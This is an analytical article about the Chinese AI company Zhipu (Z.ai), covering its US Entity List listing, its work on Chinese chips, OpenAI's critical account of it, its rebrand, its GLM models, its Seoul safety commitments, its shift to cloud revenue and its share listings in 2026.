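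Funds from Beijing and Tianjin had already invested RMB 1,750 million the month before this decision, nearly half of what the nine local funds contributed to the round. State investment therefore cannot have been simply a rescue after the decision.

Suppliers anywhere in the world need a US licence to provide a company on the Entity List with American goods, software or technology, foreign products with more than a certain share of controlled American content, or some foreign products made with American technology. When Zhipu went public, this requirement did not automatically extend to subsidiaries outside the list. The restrictions also did not forbid anyone to buy Zhipu's services. They added to separate rules that had limited sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022.

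Being on the Entity List also affected Zhipu's fundraising. A US rule on investment in Chinese technology barred Americans from buying shares in a company on the list until the shares traded publicly, so Zhipu excluded American investors from its Hong Kong offering.

In its listing document, Zhipu says it did not rely on any item subject to US export rules between 2022 and mid-2025. This is surprising because the company sponsored GLM-130B's training on Nvidia chips in 2022. The statement may be true in a narrow legal sense if Zhipu rented time on machines it did not own, since the rules mainly govern the supply of goods and technology. Zhipu warns investors that the US government might also restrict cloud computing, and cites a bill in Congress that would do so.

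### Chinese chips

Developers who replace Nvidia chips have to rewrite the low-level code that divides a model's calculations among the processors and moves data between them, and code that runs fast on one make of chip may run slowly on another. By June 2025 Zhipu's models worked on more than 40 types of Chinese and foreign chip. This also helped on-premise sales, since a state customer that had bought Chinese servers could still run GLM.

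For GLM-5, its main model of early 2026, Zhipu wrote code that merges several operations into one and lets Chinese chips calculate while they wait for data. The company says the model runs about as efficiently on these chips as on leading international ones. That claim concerns running a finished model, which is easier to move to new hardware than training. Zhipu has trained at least one model, the image generator GLM-Image, on Huawei chips. The company has reported that demand has exceeded its computing capacity since February 2026.

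### OpenAI's account and sales to foreign governments

*Chinese Progress at the Front*, an analysis of Zhipu that OpenAI published in June 2025, said that the company's leaders often met Communist Party officials, including Premier Li Qiang, and that it had received more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment. According to OpenAI, Zhipu was offering AI systems to governments in Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. OpenAI argued that Zhipu aimed to establish Chinese systems and standards in emerging markets before American or European companies could establish theirs.

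OpenAI had a commercial interest in this story. It had launched OpenAI for Countries, its own programme for selling AI infrastructure to governments, the month before, and some of the same countries were potential customers. Its account may still be right, and parts of it are easy to check.

OpenAI's figure of $1.4 billion in state investment looks too high. Zhipu had raised only RMB 8.36 billion (about $1.2 billion) from all its investors by the end of May 2025. The nine local funds had provided about $540 million of that, counting an earlier investment by Beijing's AI fund. Including every fund with some state money would raise the state total, but it could not reach $1.4 billion unless OpenAI was counting promises, loans or purchases of existing shares. The meetings with officials are plausible and show that Zhipu had access to them. But executives of large technology companies meet political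 leaders in most countries, and a meeting alone is poor evidence that the leaders direct the company.

Zhipu describes its foreign sales much as OpenAI does. Reporting as Knowledge Atlas Technology, it says it is supplying "national-level" model infrastructure abroad as "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country can control itself. But the sums were small when OpenAI was writing. In the first half of 2025, on-premise revenue from Southeast Asia, including Malaysia and Singapore, was RMB 17.9 million, a figure that does not separate governments from companies. On-premise revenue from everywhere else outside mainland China was RMB 0.9 million, some of it from the United States. If Zhipu had installed systems for the governments of Saudi Arabia, the Emirates or Kenya by then, it had booked almost no revenue from that work.

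## The Z.ai brand: the change of name and the market abroad

Zhipu's sales to foreign institutions were still tiny in the first half of 2025, but it was also seeking customers among software developers abroad, who could download its models or pay to use them online without dealing with its staff. From April 2025, Zhipu used the name Z.ai with these developers.

At first, Z.ai was only a brand name. Zhipu's registered name, which identifies it in contracts and share registers, is Chinese because it is a mainland company. Its English name on Hong Kong's register of non-Hong Kong companies became Z.AI only in July 2026.

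| From | Name | Use |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 智谱 (Zhipu), short for 北京智谱华章科技 | Chinese brand and company name, both still in use |
| April 2025 | Z.ai | International brand and website |
| August 2025 or earlier | Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited | English company name until July 2026 |
| 8 July 2026 | Z.AI Co., Ltd. | English company name registered in Hong Kong |
| 17 July 2026 | Z.AI | English stock name, replacing "Knowledge Atlas" |

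The two July dates come from *Change of the English Name of the Company* (2026), in which Zhipu also confirmed that its Chinese company and stock names would not change. It is less clear when Zhipu began using the Knowledge Atlas name. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Made-in-Beijing' Large-Scale Model GLM-4.5 Released, Drawing Global Media Attention* (2025) used a version of it on 4 August 2025, with "Z.ai" in brackets. The "Joint Stock" part probably dates from no earlier than 26 March 2025, when Zhipu converted from a limited liability company into a joint stock company.

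### Dating the rebrand

On 28 July 2025, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote in *GLM-4.5* (2025) that the company had changed its name a few months earlier, "at least in English". Accounts of the company often date the rebrand to that July. The company introduced itself as "formerly known as Zhipu" in *Z.ai Releases GLM-4.5, Setting New Standards for AI Performance and Accessibility* (2025), published the same day as Willison's piece.

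Zhipu changed its name to Z.ai in April 2025, but only in English. On 14 April it released a group of models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters, and its code repository, *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025), directed users to Z.ai to try them for free. The English press release of 15 April, *Z.ai Unveils New GLM Open-Source Models with World-Class Reasoning Performance* (2025), called the company "Z.ai (formerly Zhipu)". In Chinese, the company announced the same models under the name 智谱 (Zhipu) and presented Z.ai only as a new web address. July is the better-remembered date, probably because GLM-4.5, released that month, drew far more attention abroad.

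Use of the two names is still mixed. China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) calls the company "Zhipu AI, or Z.ai in overseas markets". The Chinese press has begun to print both names together, as 每经网's *中国移动与智谱（Z.ai）正式签署合作协议* (2026) did that November.

### What Zhipu sold as Z.ai

GLM-4.5 was the first major model Zhipu launched under the new name. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 355 billion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. It therefore needs about a quarter of the computing per token that GLM-130B did, although it is nearly three times as large. All of its parameters still have to fit in memory, which takes about 178 gigabytes even at four bits each. A smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. Willison ran a compressed copy of it on a laptop.

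Zhipu released both models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software provided they keep the copyright notice. It had first used this licence for the April models. Its older models came with Zhipu's own licence terms, which a company's lawyers would have had to read before the company built a product on them.

On 12 tests that Zhipu chose and ran, GLM-4.5 came third, behind OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. Willison noted that nobody had yet published independent results, and that the comparison left out Meta's and Mistral's models. Zhipu charged as little as $0.11 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. At those rates, it would have cost $2.20 for GLM-4.5 to read transcripts of 10,000 phone calls, each 2,000 tokens long, and another $0.28 to write a 100-token summary of each.

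Later in 2025 Zhipu added the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers. A coding agent reads and edits a project's files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. It sends text to the model at every step, so a single repair can use many tokens, and a subscription makes the bill predictable. In September 2025, after Anthropic cut off Chinese-owned companies, Zhipu offered to move users of Anthropic's Claude models to its own cheaper plans, according to DoNews' *智谱AI*, a Chinese index of news about the company. It had made a similar offer to OpenAI's Chinese users a year earlier.

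Selling subscriptions differs greatly from installing a model in a bank, since a subscriber can start within minutes and leave the next month. The company kept its older business and also offered GLM-4.5 for on-premise deployment.

After Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026, demand nearly exhausted its computing capacity and the company temporarily stopped selling the Coding Plan, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). In August it opened the plan to all users. The latest model on the plan is GLM-5.4, which can interpret images and handle a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

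### The Seoul commitments

Foreign governments dealt with Zhipu before it had an international brand. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to assess whether their most advanced models could cause severe harm and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

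Zhipu says in *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that outside teams assess a model's high-risk abilities before the company releases the weights, and that only verified researchers and institutions can use the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. This restriction can work on Zhipu's own servers, but it does much less once people can download the weights and run or retrain the model themselves. The safety of open models therefore depends heavily on the tests before release.

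### Why the name changed

Zhipu has explained the change only briefly. Knowledge Atlas' *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), the filing that proposed the new registered name, cites only "actual operational needs". The company probably wanted to end confusion over its names. By then it sold products as Z.ai and traded as Knowledge Atlas, while much of the press called it Zhipu.

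That explains why the registered name followed the brand, but not why Zhipu chose the brand. The closest it came to giving a reason in April 2025 was in *Z.ai Unveils New GLM Open-Source Models with World-Class Reasoning Performance*, which said the new website would be the main place to try Zhipu's latest models. A brand that is also a web address suits that purpose. It may also have mattered that many English speakers find "Zhipu" hard to spell or pronounce.

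Zhipu adopted the name three months after the United States put it on the Entity List. The timing suggests that it may have hoped to look less Chinese or to escape the effects of the restrictions. A new brand could not have helped it escape them, because they apply to the company whatever it calls itself, and its Chinese legal name stayed the same.

The first aim is harder to rule out, since the name "Z.ai" doesn't show where the company comes from. But Zhipu made little effort to hide its origins. In the GLM-4.5 press release it called itself "a leading Chinese AI company" and gave its old name in the first sentence. It also boasted that OpenAI had named it as a capable rival, probably a reference to the analysis OpenAI had published a month earlier as a warning. This openness makes the timing weak evidence of concealment.

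### From installations to cloud services

The business changed about a year after the brand did. The table gives revenue in millions of RMB. The first-half figures come from *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The figures for the second half of 2025 are Knowledge Atlas Technology's reported full-year results minus those for the first half.

| | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
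|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 29.1 | 161.3 | 825.2 |
| On-premise revenue | 161.8 | 372.2 | 128.7 |
| Cloud share of revenue | 15.2% | 30.2% | 86.5% |
| Cloud gross margin | −0.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| On-premise gross margin | 59.1% | 44.4% | 37.9% |

Zhipu tends to book most of its on-premise revenue late in the year, so first-half figures overstate the cloud's share of full-year revenue. The overstatement is small, because Zhipu's cloud platform earned about RMB 900 million in August 2026 alone, more than twice the company's on-premise revenue for the second half of 2025.

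The company says on-premise revenue fell because it became more selective about projects and some customers moved to its cloud service. In September 2026 it announced an option to use the cloud platform without having it keep customers' data. This removes one reason to install a model privately, though a cautious bank might still prefer its own servers.

Zhipu also publishes annualised revenue, which shows growth sooner than the accounts do. DoNews puts the API platform's annualised revenue at RMB 1.7 billion in March 2026, or about RMB 142 million a month. That fits the accounts, in which cloud revenue averaged RMB 138 million a month in the first half. According to *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, annualised revenue was $1 billion in early July and $1.6 billion in August. Zhipu calculated the August figure by multiplying that month's revenue by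 12.

The July figure implies about RMB 560 million a month, over two-thirds of total cloud revenue for the previous six months. If revenue in April and May was no lower than in March, June's cannot have been more than about RMB 400 million. Sales must have jumped around the start of July, or Zhipu based the figure on a few unusually good days. In September, Zhipu raised its year-end target from $2.4 billion to $3 billion.

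Subscriptions probably account for only a small part of this. Companies normally book subscription revenue over the period the customer has paid for, and Zhipu booked only RMB 99.6 million of its first-half revenue that way. If it books the Coding Plan that way too, most of its cloud revenue came from customers who pay for what they use. They can cut their spending at any time, so one month's revenue multiplied by 12 is a risky forecast.

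Zhipu no longer relies on very low prices. By the end of August 2026, its average API price had roughly doubled since the start of the year, and the number of tokens it processed had risen more than fortyfold. Revenue grew by less than the product of those two increases, perhaps because much of the traffic was free or went to cheaper models. The company is still not profitable. In the first half of the year, its gross profit was RMB 251.6 million, while it spent RMB 2,131.2 million on research.

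### The share listings

Selling shares has covered much of the gap. Zhipu began preparing for a listing in April 2025 with the investment bank CICC, and *Zhipu AI Kicks Off IPO Race as OpenAI Tightens Global Lead* (2025) described Shanghai and Hong Kong as possible venues. Bloomberg reported later that year that the company was considering moving the offering to Hong Kong, and Zhipu listed there on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share. It raised HK$4.9 billion after costs, including the proceeds of extra shares issued in February. The share price reached HK$2,980 in late June, and in July Zhipu sold new shares at HK$1,588 each for HK$31.4 billion, more than six times what the listing had raised. By 17 September the price had fallen to HK$740. Zhipu had also proposed on 1 June to issue new shares in Shanghai, equal to between 2 and 8 per cent of its enlarged capital. It planned to raise RMB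 15 billion there and spend RMB 12 billion of it on its models. 财新网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026) reports that the preparations reached the regulator's acceptance check in June. Zhipu had almost certainly not listed in Shanghai by 30 November, because its monthly return to the Hong Kong exchange, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), still lists 224,528,485 unlisted shares, exactly the number that would start trading in Shanghai after a listing there.

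### How much of the business is abroad

Developers in China also use this kind of cloud service, so growth in the cloud business does not necessarily mean growth abroad. Zhipu's interim results do not break down revenue by country. The company reported 7.4 million users on its cloud platform by the end of August 2026 but did not say where they were. Its claim to operate in 218 countries and regions is weak evidence of the size of its business abroad. The United Nations has 193 members, so the total must include many territories, and a handful of users may be enough for a place to be counted.

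There is better evidence that foreign developers want the models. In June 2026, *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank in the world's top three on a major benchmark. That August, Zhipu tested GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously, as "Ox-Alpha", on OpenCode, a coding tool, and OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Within a week it was the most-used model on both, and in six days it processed more than 62 trillion tokens. Because the developers did not know who had made it, neither the Z.ai name nor the company's nationality can have influenced them much. However, use during a test is not revenue, and some of the traffic may have come from China.

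Zhipu has also begun to sell through other companies' clouds, so it does not have to supply all the computing itself. In September 2026 it told investors that it had signed revenue-sharing agreements with Chinese and foreign cloud providers and expected the first revenue from them in October. In November it named one partner, the state-owned Chinese telephone company China Mobile, which will offer GLM models on its cloud platform.
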